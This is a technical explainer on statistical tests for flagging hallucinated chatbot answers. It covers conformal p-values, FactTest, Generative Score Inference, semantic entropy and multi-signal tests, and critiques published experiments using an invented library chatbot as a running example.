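To set the cut-off, the tester scores the n₀ calibration answers known to be wrong, with higher scores for answers that seem more likely to be correct. If a wrong answer had probability exactly α of scoring above a given cut-off, the number of these answers above it would follow a binomial distribution with n₀ trials and probability α. The tester chooses a cut-off with so few wrong answers above it that, under this distribution, a count that low or lower has probability at most δ. If the calibration set is so small that even a count of zero has probability greater than δ, the method cannot certify any cut-off.

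The library's staff can use the same calculation with their own null hypothesis. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, they should flag an answer only when k is at most 29, instead of 39. The test loses some power, but the 5% limit probably holds for the calibration set they actually have.

Nie and colleagues tested FactTest mostly on small open models, with α at 5%. Models were often far more accurate on the questions they still answered than on all questions. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, OpenLLaMA-3B answered 37% of all questions correctly, and between 60% and 78% of those that FactTest let through, depending on the scoring method. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, doesn't provide all the probabilities some scores need, so the researchers calculated the scores with open models instead. Its accuracy on ParaRel rose from 53% to between 77% and 86%.

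The measured Type I error rate exceeded 5% in 10 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and score in the main results, and the highest was 6.9%. The guarantee allows for some failures, so this doesn't contradict it, and part of the excess may come from chance variation in the test questions.

Limiting Type I errors did not always make the remaining answers more accurate. On WiCE, a multiple-choice task about claims from Wikipedia, OpenLLaMA-7B was right on 73% of all questions but on only 50% of those that one version of FactTest certified. These figures imply that the method certified about 7% of the wrong answers and less than 3% of the correct ones. That version scored how much five repeated answers varied, and on this task the model was apparently more consistent when it was wrong. A tester who wants most certified answers to be correct should measure their accuracy directly or limit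 the false discovery rate.

### Extensions since 2025

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a batch of answers, but a chatbot's visitors expect an immediate reply. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts Conformal Alignment to answers that arrive one at a time while still controlling the false discovery rate. Its experiments used TriviaQA and CoQA, with 400 questions for training, 400 for calibration and 200 for testing. The method can later reject an answer it had accepted, which is more useful when answers are waiting to be published than when a visitor has already read them.

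*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) presents a method that updates the calibration set once the true status of an answer is known. The method also adjusts the significance level from one answer to the next. A service where experts check each answer soon afterwards could use this. The library could use it only if a librarian regularly wrote references for new questions.

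The staff must also choose the target q before they see the results. If a target of 10% produces 18 flags and a librarian has time to check 30, raising the target afterwards invalidates the original guarantee. Zhu and Simeone replace p-values with e-variables so that users can choose the number of selections after seeing the data. For each choice, their method estimates the share of wrong selections, and the ratio of the actual share to the estimate is at most 1 on average. The estimate is therefore only an approximate upper limit on the false discovery rate, but this seems acceptable because it lets the staff match the number of flags to the time available.

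Several methods limit the error rate among accepted answers without the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two. *COIN* calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each cut-off, and LEC rewrites the limit as a condition on an average, which allows a less cautious cut-off. The 2026 paper's own method is simple to add to an existing model, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. A guarantee that holds at any sample size is safer for a library with a few hundred references.

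For questions with short answers, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates only on hallucinated answers, as the hospital does in the earlier example, so that the test catches at least a chosen share of hallucinations.

Other researchers apply the guarantees to parts of an answer. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues treat each detail in a model's description of an image as a separate hypothesis and remove the unreliable ones. For long answers this is often more useful than a single flag, because the user doesn't have to discard the rest of the answer over one wrong date. But removing details can also leave an answer vague, and Gui and colleagues see this drawback in Mohri and Hashimoto's approach.

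All these methods need calibration cases that resemble the new ones, or a correction for the difference. *SConU* (2025) uses conformal p-values to check the resemblance. It calculates several measures of the model's uncertainty about a question, combines their p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and declines to answer if the question seems too different from the calibration set. *CoFact*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, instead extends the guarantees for factual claims to cases where the new questions differ from the calibration questions.

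## Predicting the score distribution from the question

Conformal p-values limit false alarms whatever risk score g the library's staff use, but a better g catches more hallucinations. Tian and Shen's method, Generative Score Inference, produces a risk score by simulating the values S might take for a new question. In their experiment, it caught more hallucinations than two rival methods. But it predicts from the question alone, so it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question.

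### From past scores to a probability

The method has five steps:

1. The tester calculates S for every past answer that has a reference.
2. A generative model learns from these cases how the distribution of S depends on the question.
3. When a new question arrives, the model simulates 1,000 values of S for it.
4. The tester counts the simulated values above c. If 117 of them are, the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated is 0.117.
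5. The tester flags the answer if this estimate is above a cut-off, which comes from a separate validation set.

The generative model is a conditional diffusion model. Diffusion models are best known for making images, but this one makes a single number. During training, the software takes an actual score s and mixes it with random noise ε from a standard bell curve. In the simplest version,

noisy score = e^(−t) × s + √(1 − e^(−2t)) × ε

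The result is s itself when t is 0, about 0.37s + 0.93ε when t is 1, and almost pure noise when t is large. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy score, t and an embedding of the question. To simulate a score for a new question, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Repeating this with fresh noise each time gives 1,000 scores, which approximate the distribution of S for that question.

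For a fixed c, the tester needs only P(S > c), which an ordinary classifier could estimate directly. Simulating scores has two possible advantages. First, with c at 0.7, scores of 0.05 and 0.69 get the same yes-or-no label, so a classifier trained on those labels can't learn from the difference between them, but the diffusion model can. Second, if the staff later lower c to 0.5, they can recount the simulated scores without training a new model, although they would need a new cut-off.

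### The direction of the rule

Tian and Shen give two rules for flagging an answer and treat them as equivalent, but the rules point in opposite directions.

The first rule uses a prediction set, a range meant to contain the actual S with probability 1 − α. Their set contains every score up to q, the (1 − α) quantile of the simulated scores. The tester flags the answer if c lies outside the set. Since the set has no lower limit, c can only be outside it by being greater than q, and then

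P(S > c) ≤ P(S > q) ≤ α

This rule therefore flags the answers that are most likely to be acceptable. For example, if α is 0.05 and 95% of the simulated scores are at most 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 is outside the set, so the rule flags the answer even though its estimated chance of being hallucinated is at most 5%.

The second rule flags an answer when P(S > c) is greater than α. The direction of this inequality is correct, and the published examples follow it.

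A prediction set that starts at the α quantile and extends upward can also give a sensible rule. Then c is outside the set when P(S ≤ c) < α, or equivalently when P(S > c) > 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the tester would flag only answers that are more than 95% likely to be hallucinated.

Comparing P(S > c) with α does not by itself limit the false alarm rate to α. Suppose every answer from a chatbot has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, and the model estimates this perfectly. With α at 0.05, the second rule flags every answer, so the false alarm rate is 100%. To limit the rate, the tester has to try a series of cut-offs in the validation step and check how many acceptable answers each one flags. The table shows invented results for 140 validation answers.

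| Cut-off on P(S > c) | Acceptable answers flagged | Hallucinated answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 of 120 (15%) | 16 of 20 |
| 0.08 | 6 of 120 (5%) | 11 of 20 |
| 0.20 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 5 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 120 (0%) | 1 of 20 |

Three of these cut-offs keep the false alarm rate within 5%, and the smallest of them, 0.08, catches the most hallucinations. Tian and Shen, however, say to select the largest cut-off that meets the limit. Here that rule selects 0.50, which catches one hallucination, and if the series went up to 1, it would select a cut-off that flags nothing. Their own cut-off was 0.078, so their software presumably selected the smallest.

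The wording probably comes from their experiments on prediction intervals, where it is correct. They adopted the validation step from Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (*Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, 2023), who choose the narrowest interval that still contains the outcome often enough. A larger α gives a narrower interval, so there the tester does want the largest α that meets this condition.

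The formula for the image-captioning experiment has a similar slip. A low p-value should indicate a well-captioned image, but the formula as printed gives the lowest p-values to the images most likely to have bad captions. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the direction of every comparison on a few cases with known answers.

### The WikiQA experiment

Tian and Shen tested the method on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to questions from WikiQA. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015, *WIKIQA*) built this dataset from questions that people typed into the Bing search engine in 2010 and 2011. They matched each question with the opening section of a Wikipedia page, and paid workers marked every sentence that answered the question.

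The workers marked 1,473 sentences, which serve as the references. Tian and Shen's calibration, validation and test sets match the published split, with 1,040, 140 and 293 question-answer pairs. These pairs cover only 873, 126 and 243 questions because some questions have several answer sentences.

Whole Wikipedia sentences make awkward references because a correct reply may share few words with them. For the question of how long *I Love Lucy* was on the air, the reference gives the dates of the first and last broadcasts and the name of the network, and calls the programme only "the black-and-white series". The reply "about five and a half years" is correct but has almost no words in common with that sentence. Yang and colleagues also recorded the shortest phrase in each sentence that answers the question, and comparing replies with those phrases might give a fairer S.

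The researchers asked Llama to answer each question in one brief, complete sentence. They defined S as the embedding distance between its answer and the reference, and set c to 0.7. They compared their method with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies among repeated answers, and Conformal Alignment, Gui and colleagues' method. For each method, they estimated the probability that an answer was hallucinated and tuned a cut-off on the validation set.

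Generative Score Inference had the highest power at the false alarm rates that people are likely to use. As the permitted rate rose, its power and that of Conformal Alignment approached 100%, while semantic entropy levelled off much lower. Three examples show the estimated probabilities when the permitted rate was 5%:

| Question | S | Semantic entropy (cut-off 0.143) | Conformal Alignment (cut-off 0.102) | Generative Score Inference (cut-off 0.078) |
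|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on blink 182 album cover? | 0.883 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.117 (flagged) |
| What is a popular people meter? | 0.418 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| When did Proof die? | 0.820 | 0.159 (flagged) | 0.104 (flagged) | 0.132 (flagged) |

Semantic entropy gave the first two questions the same probability. Ties like this probably explain why its power levelled off. If Llama answers many questions consistently, their answers all get the lowest possible score, and the test can't flag the hallucinations among them without also flagging the acceptable ones.

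People verified the reference answers, but the labels for Llama's answers came from applying a threshold of 0.7 to the embedding distance. Tian and Shen nevertheless write that the verdicts on the second and third questions mirror human judgments.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A threshold of 0.7 is lenient for embedding distance, so hallucinated answers may be rare in this dataset. If they make up 10% of the 293 test answers, there are only about 29 of them, and detecting one more would raise the measured power by more than 3 percentage points.

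### What the rivals had to work with

The running times raise doubts about whether the experiment tested Conformal Alignment as its developers designed it:

| Method | Training | Use on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Score Inference | 51 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Conformal Alignment | 45 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | 844 seconds | 4 hours |

Semantic entropy is slow because Llama must generate ten answers to each question. The four hours probably cover all 1,473 pairs, not just the test set, which would be about ten seconds per question.

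Gui and colleagues took most inputs for the original Conformal Alignment from 20 replies to each question, and collecting those replies should take longer than semantic entropy does. Tian and Shen report less than 0.01 seconds for their version, so they either left out the collection time or didn't use these inputs. They attribute the short time to the method needing only one pass through its classifier, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They list the classifier's settings but not its inputs.

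The most likely explanation is that the classifier received the same question embedding as the diffusion model. If so, the experiment compared two ways of learning from one embedding. This comparison is useful and its result favours the diffusion model, but it doesn't show that Generative Score Inference is better than the published Conformal Alignment, which also used the overlap among repeated answers. A question embedding can't capture that overlap directly.

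The researchers may have put the classifier at a further disadvantage by choosing its settings based on accuracy, the share of answers it labelled correctly. When 90% of answers are acceptable, a classifier that calls every answer acceptable is 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier ranks answers by risk. AUROC, which measures that ranking, would have been a better criterion.

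All three methods used reference answers only to learn from past cases. For semantic entropy, a logistic regression trained on labels based on the references turned the variation among answers into a probability. Tian and Shen nevertheless say that semantic entropy doesn't use reference answers, and they attribute their own method's success partly to this difference.

### One verdict for every answer to a question

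Tian and Shen's second explanation is that their method produces "answer-specific credibility sets". This contradicts their appendix, where the diffusion model's only information about the case is an embedding of the question, made up of 4,096 numbers from Llama itself. The answer is not an input, so every answer to a question gets the same estimate, apart from small random differences between simulations.

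For example, Llama gave three answers to the question of when the rapper Proof died. The first, mentioned earlier, has the right date but the wrong city and cause of death. The other two put his death in 2020 and 1953. All three have the same estimate, 0.132, and the same flag.

The paper gives only one S, 0.820, for the three answers. That seems too high for the first answer, which matches the reference on name, profession, state and date, so it may belong to one of the others. If it does belong to the first, the test labelled an answer with the correct date as a hallucination.

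A detector that used only the question would have limited power, even if its estimates were perfect. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. On 400 hard ones, half its answers are hallucinated, and on the other 600, all are acceptable. Even if the detector identifies every hard question, it can't distinguish the hallucinated answers to those questions from the acceptable ones. There are 800 acceptable answers, so a 5% false alarm rate allows 40 false alarms. The detector can therefore flag 80 answers to hard questions, catching about 40 of the 200 hallucinations, a power of about 20%.

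This limit matters less when the chatbot always gives the same answer to a question. Tian and Shen used a temperature of 1, which makes answers vary. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0, which makes answers nearly fixed, and tried to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be correct. Their predictor could in principle have been almost perfect, but it still missed some errors. For example, it predicted with high confidence that Mistral 7B would give the right birth year for A. A. Milne, but the model's answer was off by ten years.

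If a prediction ignores the answer, the library could run it before the chatbot replies and send risky questions directly to a librarian instead of generating an answer. But the staff couldn't use it to choose the best of several answers or to check whether a second attempt was better than the first. If a librarian corrected a flagged answer, the corrected version would get the same flag.

The obvious improvement is to also give the diffusion model an embedding of the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests that this could help. In that study, language models wrote conclusions, and ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the models' internal states did. Under a strict standard, the AUROC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the internal states. The gain would probably be smaller for fluent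 hallucinations, because the models in that study often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot.

### How well predictions from questions transfer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide better evidence about how much a question reveals. One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the WikiQA experiment. They compared two predictors trained on TriviaQA.

One predictor used an OpenAI embedding of the question. The other used Llama's activations, the numbers inside the network after it has read the question. It averaged the activations separately for questions Llama later answered correctly and those it answered wrongly, then measured how far a new question's activations lay along the line from the wrong-answer average to the correct-answer average. The table gives the AUROC on each kind of question.

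| Test questions | Question embedding | Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| Countries of cities | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.858 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.558 | 0.534 |

Both predictors work fairly well on familiar kinds of question. The question embedding loses most of its value on new kinds, which suggests that it mainly learned which TriviaQA topics are difficult for Llama. The activations transfer better, except to word problems. Tian and Shen took their embedding from Llama, so their method may transfer more like the activations, but they tested it only on WikiQA.

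The predictor that uses activations is also very simple. It performed robustly with as few as 160 training questions and took less than three minutes to train on 10,000. It would be a good additional baseline for the diffusion model, because the comparison would show whether simulating the distribution of S improves on a linear fit to the same kind of data.

For WikiQA, an even simpler comparison worth including might use only the length and type of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that a few similar measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new data better than any predictor based on the model's internal state before it answered. In WikiQA, questions about when someone died often have a long biographical sentence as their reference, and a short correct answer will be far from it. A detector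 could then appear to predict hallucinations when it has only learned which questions have long references.

The drop in performance on unfamiliar questions supports Tian and Shen's view that their experiment is most relevant to "domains with audited historical responses". For the library, this means training the model on past questions from its own visitors, since a model trained on public quiz questions might be poor at predicting which local history questions the chatbot gets wrong.

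### The coverage theorem

Tian and Shen also prove a theorem about how often their prediction set contains the actual score. The theorem is appealing because it applies to each question separately. Standard conformal guarantees are averages over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups than for others. On one set of US medical data, Alaa and colleagues found that standard conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value for 89% of people overall but for only 19% in the worst of ten subgroups. Similarly, a library with an overall false alarm rate of 5% could have a rate of 1% on one topic and 20% on another.

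No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without making assumptions about the data, as Alaa and colleagues note. Tian and Shen assume that the diffusion model comes close to the true distribution of S. Let τ be the largest acceptable difference between the probabilities that the true and learned distributions give to any event, and let ε be the error from simulating only m scores. The theorem states that the coverage for a given question is within ε + τ of 1 − α, with probability at least

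1 − 2e^(−2mε²) − β

where β limits the chance that the diffusion model's error exceeds τ. The simulation error is easy to control. With 1,000 simulated scores, ε can be as small as 0.043 while its term in the formula stays at 5%, and with 10,000 it can be 0.014.

The difficulty lies in β. For diffusion models, Tian and Shen derive

β = (C/τ) × n^(−r/(d + 1 + 2r)) × (log n)^k

Here n is the number of calibration cases, d is the number of values that describe the question, and r measures how smoothly the distribution of S changes. C and k are unspecified positive constants.

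In the WikiQA experiment, n is 1,040 and d is 4,096. If r is 2, the middle factor is 1,040^(−2/4,101), or about 0.997. It would be 1 if the calibration data contributed nothing. Unless C is very small, β is greater than 1, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative.

More data would not fix this, because halving the middle factor would take at least 10^600 cases. For any realistic dataset size, (log n)^k grows faster than the middle factor shrinks, so the bound gets worse as n increases.

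The formula also assumes that S can take any real value, but embedding distance is always between 0 and 2. This may matter little in practice, and transforming the scores could fix it.

A vacuous bound is not evidence that the method fails, because the bound allows for distributions that depend on all 4,096 values in complicated ways. Real questions probably vary along far fewer dimensions. One predictor needed only 160 questions, which is a sign of this.

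The method also did well on five datasets of ordinary numerical records, where the theory is more favourable. One dataset has nine measurements for each of 45,730 proteins, and about 19,000 of these proteins were available for calibration. The middle factor for this dataset is about 0.24. With a coverage target of 90%, actual coverage was 89% to 91% across the five datasets and 80% to 88% in the worst subgroups. The intervals were 9% to 24% shorter than those from the method of Alaa and colleagues, with equal or better coverage in the worst subgroups.

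These experiments also suggest that a diffusion model is often unnecessary. Tian and Shen tried a much simpler generator, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the inputs. On four of the five datasets, its coverage in the worst subgroup was within one percentage point of the diffusion model's. It produced its scores in less than 0.3 seconds, while the diffusion model took 69 to 361 seconds. On the fifth, about medical spending, its worst-subgroup coverage was 40%, half the diffusion model's. The library's staff could start with the simpler generator and switch only if it did badly on some types of question.

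### How much the validation set can guarantee

The theorem gives no usable limit at this size, so the false alarm rate in the WikiQA experiment depends on the 140 validation answers. If 120 of them are acceptable, as in the earlier invented table, and the cut-off flags six of these, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The real uncertainty is probably slightly greater because some questions appear more than once. With 500 acceptable validation answers and 25 false alarms, the interval would be about 3% to 7%.

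The rule for choosing the cut-off also allows slightly too many false alarms on average. If the tester picks the lowest cut-off that flags no more than six of the 120, the test flags a new acceptable answer whenever it ranks among the seven riskiest of 121, which happens 5.8% of the time.

A third problem is that Tian and Shen used the validation set twice, first to choose the diffusion model's settings and then to set its cut-off. The cut-off may therefore be too low, though probably not by much, because the model's main training used other data.

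The staff can solve all three problems by treating the estimate of P(S > c) as the risk score g and calculating a class-conditional p-value from answers that weren't used to build the model. With 120 acceptable answers, they would flag a new answer only if at most five of the 120 had an estimate at least as high. The average false alarm rate would then be just under 5% as long as the cases are exchangeable, even if the diffusion model were badly wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% with their particular set of 120, they could allow at most one such answer instead of five.

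Tian and Shen take a similar approach to image captions. They calculate conformal p-values from 1,000 validation images and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In their experiment, the false discovery rate stayed close to its target, and the method selected more of the well-captioned images than Conformal Alignment did.

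## Using signals that need no reference answer

Tian and Shen's method predicts S from the question alone. Once the chatbot has replied, the library's staff can collect more evidence without a reference answer. They can repeat the question and compare the replies, check the probabilities that the model gave to its words, ask the model whether its answer is correct, or search for supporting documents. Each of these signals misses certain errors:

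| Signal | What it measures | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | Whether the model gives the same answer each time | False answers that the model repeats |
| Token probabilities | How predictable the answer's words were for the model | False answers in predictable words |
| The model's own estimate | How likely the model rates its answer to be true | False answers that the model also rates as true |
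| Retrieved passages | Whether documents support the answer | Errors that the documents share, and claims that no document covers |

Only retrieved passages add information from outside the model. If a model learned a misconception from its training data, the other three signals can all look normal.

### Token probabilities, self-assessment and retrieval

A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

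perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, its perplexity is 1.33. The minimum is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. Uncertainty about phrasing raises perplexity just as uncertainty about facts does, so a correct answer with unusual wording can have a high value.

The usual form of self-assessment is P(True). The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the token "True". How well this works depends a lot on the model. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested it on eight question sets. With Llama-2-13B-chat, an older open model, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.58, which is at best slightly better than guessing. With GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was between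 0.60 and 0.85, and it beat the 12 other methods tested on six of the eight sets.

Some retrieval methods split an answer into claims and check each one against search results. Villani and colleagues note that these methods are precise when good evidence exists, but slow, and worse when the search finds little. A retrieved passage is a weaker standard than a reference answer, because nobody has checked that it is true or that it answers the question. The staff would still need a way to compare the answer with the passage, and embedding similarity did this badly in Sinha's experiments.

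A chatbot can also read the passages before it answers, which may prevent some hallucinations. But Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that this can make a model's answers less consistent, which would complicate any test based on agreement.

### Semantic entropy

The library's test counted how many of ten replies disagreed with the chatbot's answer. Semantic entropy instead measures how widely the replies are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore belong together. If pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i, then

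semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This is the simpler of their two versions. The other weights each answer by its probability under the model and performs about equally well.

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when no two agree.

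If all ten answers are the same, they form one cluster with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, whether the answers are true or false.

The score can also be high when every answer is right. A model asked to name a Jane Austen novel might reply *Emma* four times, *Persuasion* three times and *Mansfield Park* three times. The semantic entropy is then 1.09 nats, higher than in the first example.

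Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so all ten answers in the first example share the value 0.80. The library's count depends on the answer. If the chatbot's reply matches the cluster of seven, three of the ten replies disagree with it, but if it matches the cluster of one, nine do. The count therefore gives the library information that semantic entropy does not when it decides whether to flag the reply a visitor sees.

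Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, using open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They also observed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. When Villani and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini, P(True) did better than semantic entropy on all eight question sets, and semantic entropy's AUROC never exceeded 0.65. The two experiments used different datasets and labels, but the 2024 ranking may not hold for recent models.

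The clustering step can also cause errors. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes gave the full launch date of a television service and sometimes only the year. The entailment check put these answers in separate clusters, so the model wrongly appeared uncertain.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, measured how much improving the clustering helps. They formed the clusters using a combination of exact matches, embedding similarity and entailment. They also tried asking the model each question in several wordings. The table shows AUROC on 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD. The SQuAD questions are about Wikipedia passages, but the models answered them without the passages.

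| Method | SQuAD, Llama3-8B | SQuAD, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.654 | 0.558 | 0.622 | 0.595 |
| P(True) | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| With better clustering | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| With better clustering and rewording | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.887 |

Better clustering helped in all four cases. Rewording helped Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference for Llama3-8B. Without the better clustering, rewording lowered the AUROC on SQuAD for both models, probably because more varied answers are harder to group correctly.

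### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They state that their method doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

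They argue that confabulations are nevertheless a major share of real errors. Their evidence is that semantic entropy did better than a classifier trained on the model's internal states, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This is weak evidence, because the classifier may have been a poor detector.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies the excluded errors. It defines a self-consistent error as one in which a model gives the same wrong response across repeated samples. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detector in the study had serious difficulty detecting them. Ganesh and Shokri similarly conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

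A test based on agreement can lose power when the model improves. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 hallucinated answers per 1,000 questions, and 80 of them are errors that it repeats every time. The test can't flag those 80 without also flagging all the acceptable answers that the chatbot repeats every time, so its power is at most 120 out of 200, or 60%. If a new model reduces the inconsistent errors from 120 to 30 but still makes the other 80, the total falls to 110, and the limit on the test's power falls to 30 out of 110, or 27%.

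Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model can help detect them. *Too Consistent to Detect* proposes a detector that combines the internal states of the original model with those of another one, which worked much better on self-consistent errors in three model families. The library can't read the internal states of a commercial chatbot, but the staff could ask another company's model the same question and count disagreements. This would probably still miss widespread misconceptions, since both models may have learned them from the same web pages.

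### Combining several signals in one test

Because the best signal varies between models and datasets, Li and colleagues combine several. As described earlier, their null hypothesis is that a prompt's signals follow the same distributions as for prompts that the model answers well. The test works as follows:

1. The tester samples 20 answers to each calibration prompt and compares them with the reference. A prompt counts as answered well if at least 18 of the 20 have a ROUGE-L similarity above 0.3.
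2. The tester calculates each signal for 1,000 of the well-answered prompts.
3. For a new prompt, the tester samples 20 answers and calculates the same signals.
4. Each signal gets a class-conditional p-value based on k, the number of calibration prompts whose signal is at least as high.
5. The tester compares the sorted p-values with the rising limits given earlier, and flags the prompt if any p-value is within its limit.

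The references affect only the first step. After that, the test uses nothing but the model's own answers.

Li and colleagues used four signals in their August 2025 preprint. The first two were semantic entropy and alpha semantic entropy, a variant that forms the clusters differently. The third, spectral eigenvalue, roughly counts the different meanings among the answers, allowing for partial similarity. It is 1 if all the answers mean the same thing and 3 if they form three unrelated groups of equivalent answers. The fourth, lexical similarity, measures how many words the answers share, and low similarity counts as a sign of hallucination.

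The table shows an invented prompt, tested with α at 0.1:

| Signal | k | p-value | Basic limit | Limit with allowance for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 14 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Semantic entropy | 19 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 49 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| Lexical similarity | 199 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.017 |

Under the basic limits, the test flags the prompt because the second p-value is low enough, although the first is not. Two fairly unusual signals can therefore trigger a flag, just as one very unusual signal can.

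All four signals come from the same 20 answers, so they tend to rise and fall together. The basic limits already correct for this by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below α however the signals are related.

The last column allows for an unlucky calibration set. Li and colleagues guarantee the false alarm rate with a chosen probability over the possible calibration sets, which requires dividing the limits by a further number. By their formula, this number is about 2.9 for four signals, 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, and it is close to 1 only when the calibration set is very large. With these lower limits, the test no longer flags the invented prompt. One signal alone is enough to flag a prompt only if at most 3 of the 1,000 calibration prompts have a signal as high, instead of 11.

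The published version of July 2026 uses seven signals. The table gives its results for four small open models, as the share of hallucination-prone prompts detected at a false alarm rate of 10%:

| Dataset | Combined test | Best single signal | Worst single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86–90% | 85–89% | 0–60% |
| CoQA | 74–76% | 72–75% | 37–42% |
| HaluEval | 72–77% | 69–72% | 36–42% |

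The combined test was only slightly better than the best single signal, but its users don't need to know in advance which signal is best. The 0% result was for lexical similarity with Mistral-7B, even though its AUROC was 0.86. AUROC averages over all possible false alarm rates, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still fail completely at the rate a team plans to use.

The published version reports higher power on CoQA than the preprint's 57% to 71%. The added signals can't be the only reason, because the power of spectral eigenvalue alone rose from 61% to 73% for Mistral-7B. The published version no longer mentions that the researchers set the coefficient in the limits empirically, but it still measures power at a false alarm rate of exactly 10%. Like the preprint's results, its results therefore don't show how many hallucinations the guaranteed limits would catch.

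The same problem affects another experiment, in which Li and colleagues calibrated on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA prompts. Power changed little, and they conclude that mixing calibration data does little harm. But they held the false alarm rate at 10%, so the experiment can't show whether the formula's own limits would have kept it there.

The method did worse on long answers. For Qwen3-4B on CoQA, it detected 41% of hallucination-prone prompts, while lexical similarity alone detected 58%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it detected 18% and 44% for two models, compared with 33% and 64% for lexical similarity. Two correct solutions can take different steps, so signals based on meaning score them as disagreeing. Combining signals reduces power when several of them are bad.

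The labels also favoured the lexical similarity signal, which compares answers with each other using ROUGE-L, the same metric used to label answers against the reference. When the researchers relabelled the HaluEval answers with a language model as judge, lexical similarity's power fell from 41–65% to 0–39%. The combined test still detected 75–78% of hallucinations, which is good evidence that its results don't depend on this shared metric.

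Between 63% and 75% of the TriviaQA and CoQA prompts counted as hallucination-prone for these four models, partly because three bad answers out of 20 were enough for a prompt to count. With a chatbot that rarely hallucinates, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

### A test based on token entropy

Sampling 20 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. The Calibrated Entropy Score, which Villani and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs only the answer the chatbot has already given and the model's token probabilities. At each step, the entropy of the probabilities for the next token is close to 0 if one token is almost certain, and higher if many are plausible. The null hypothesis is that the answer's token entropies are consistent with F₀, the distribution of token entropies in answers that are not hallucinated.

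F₀(x) is the share of tokens in those answers with an entropy of at most x. The score is

√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy))

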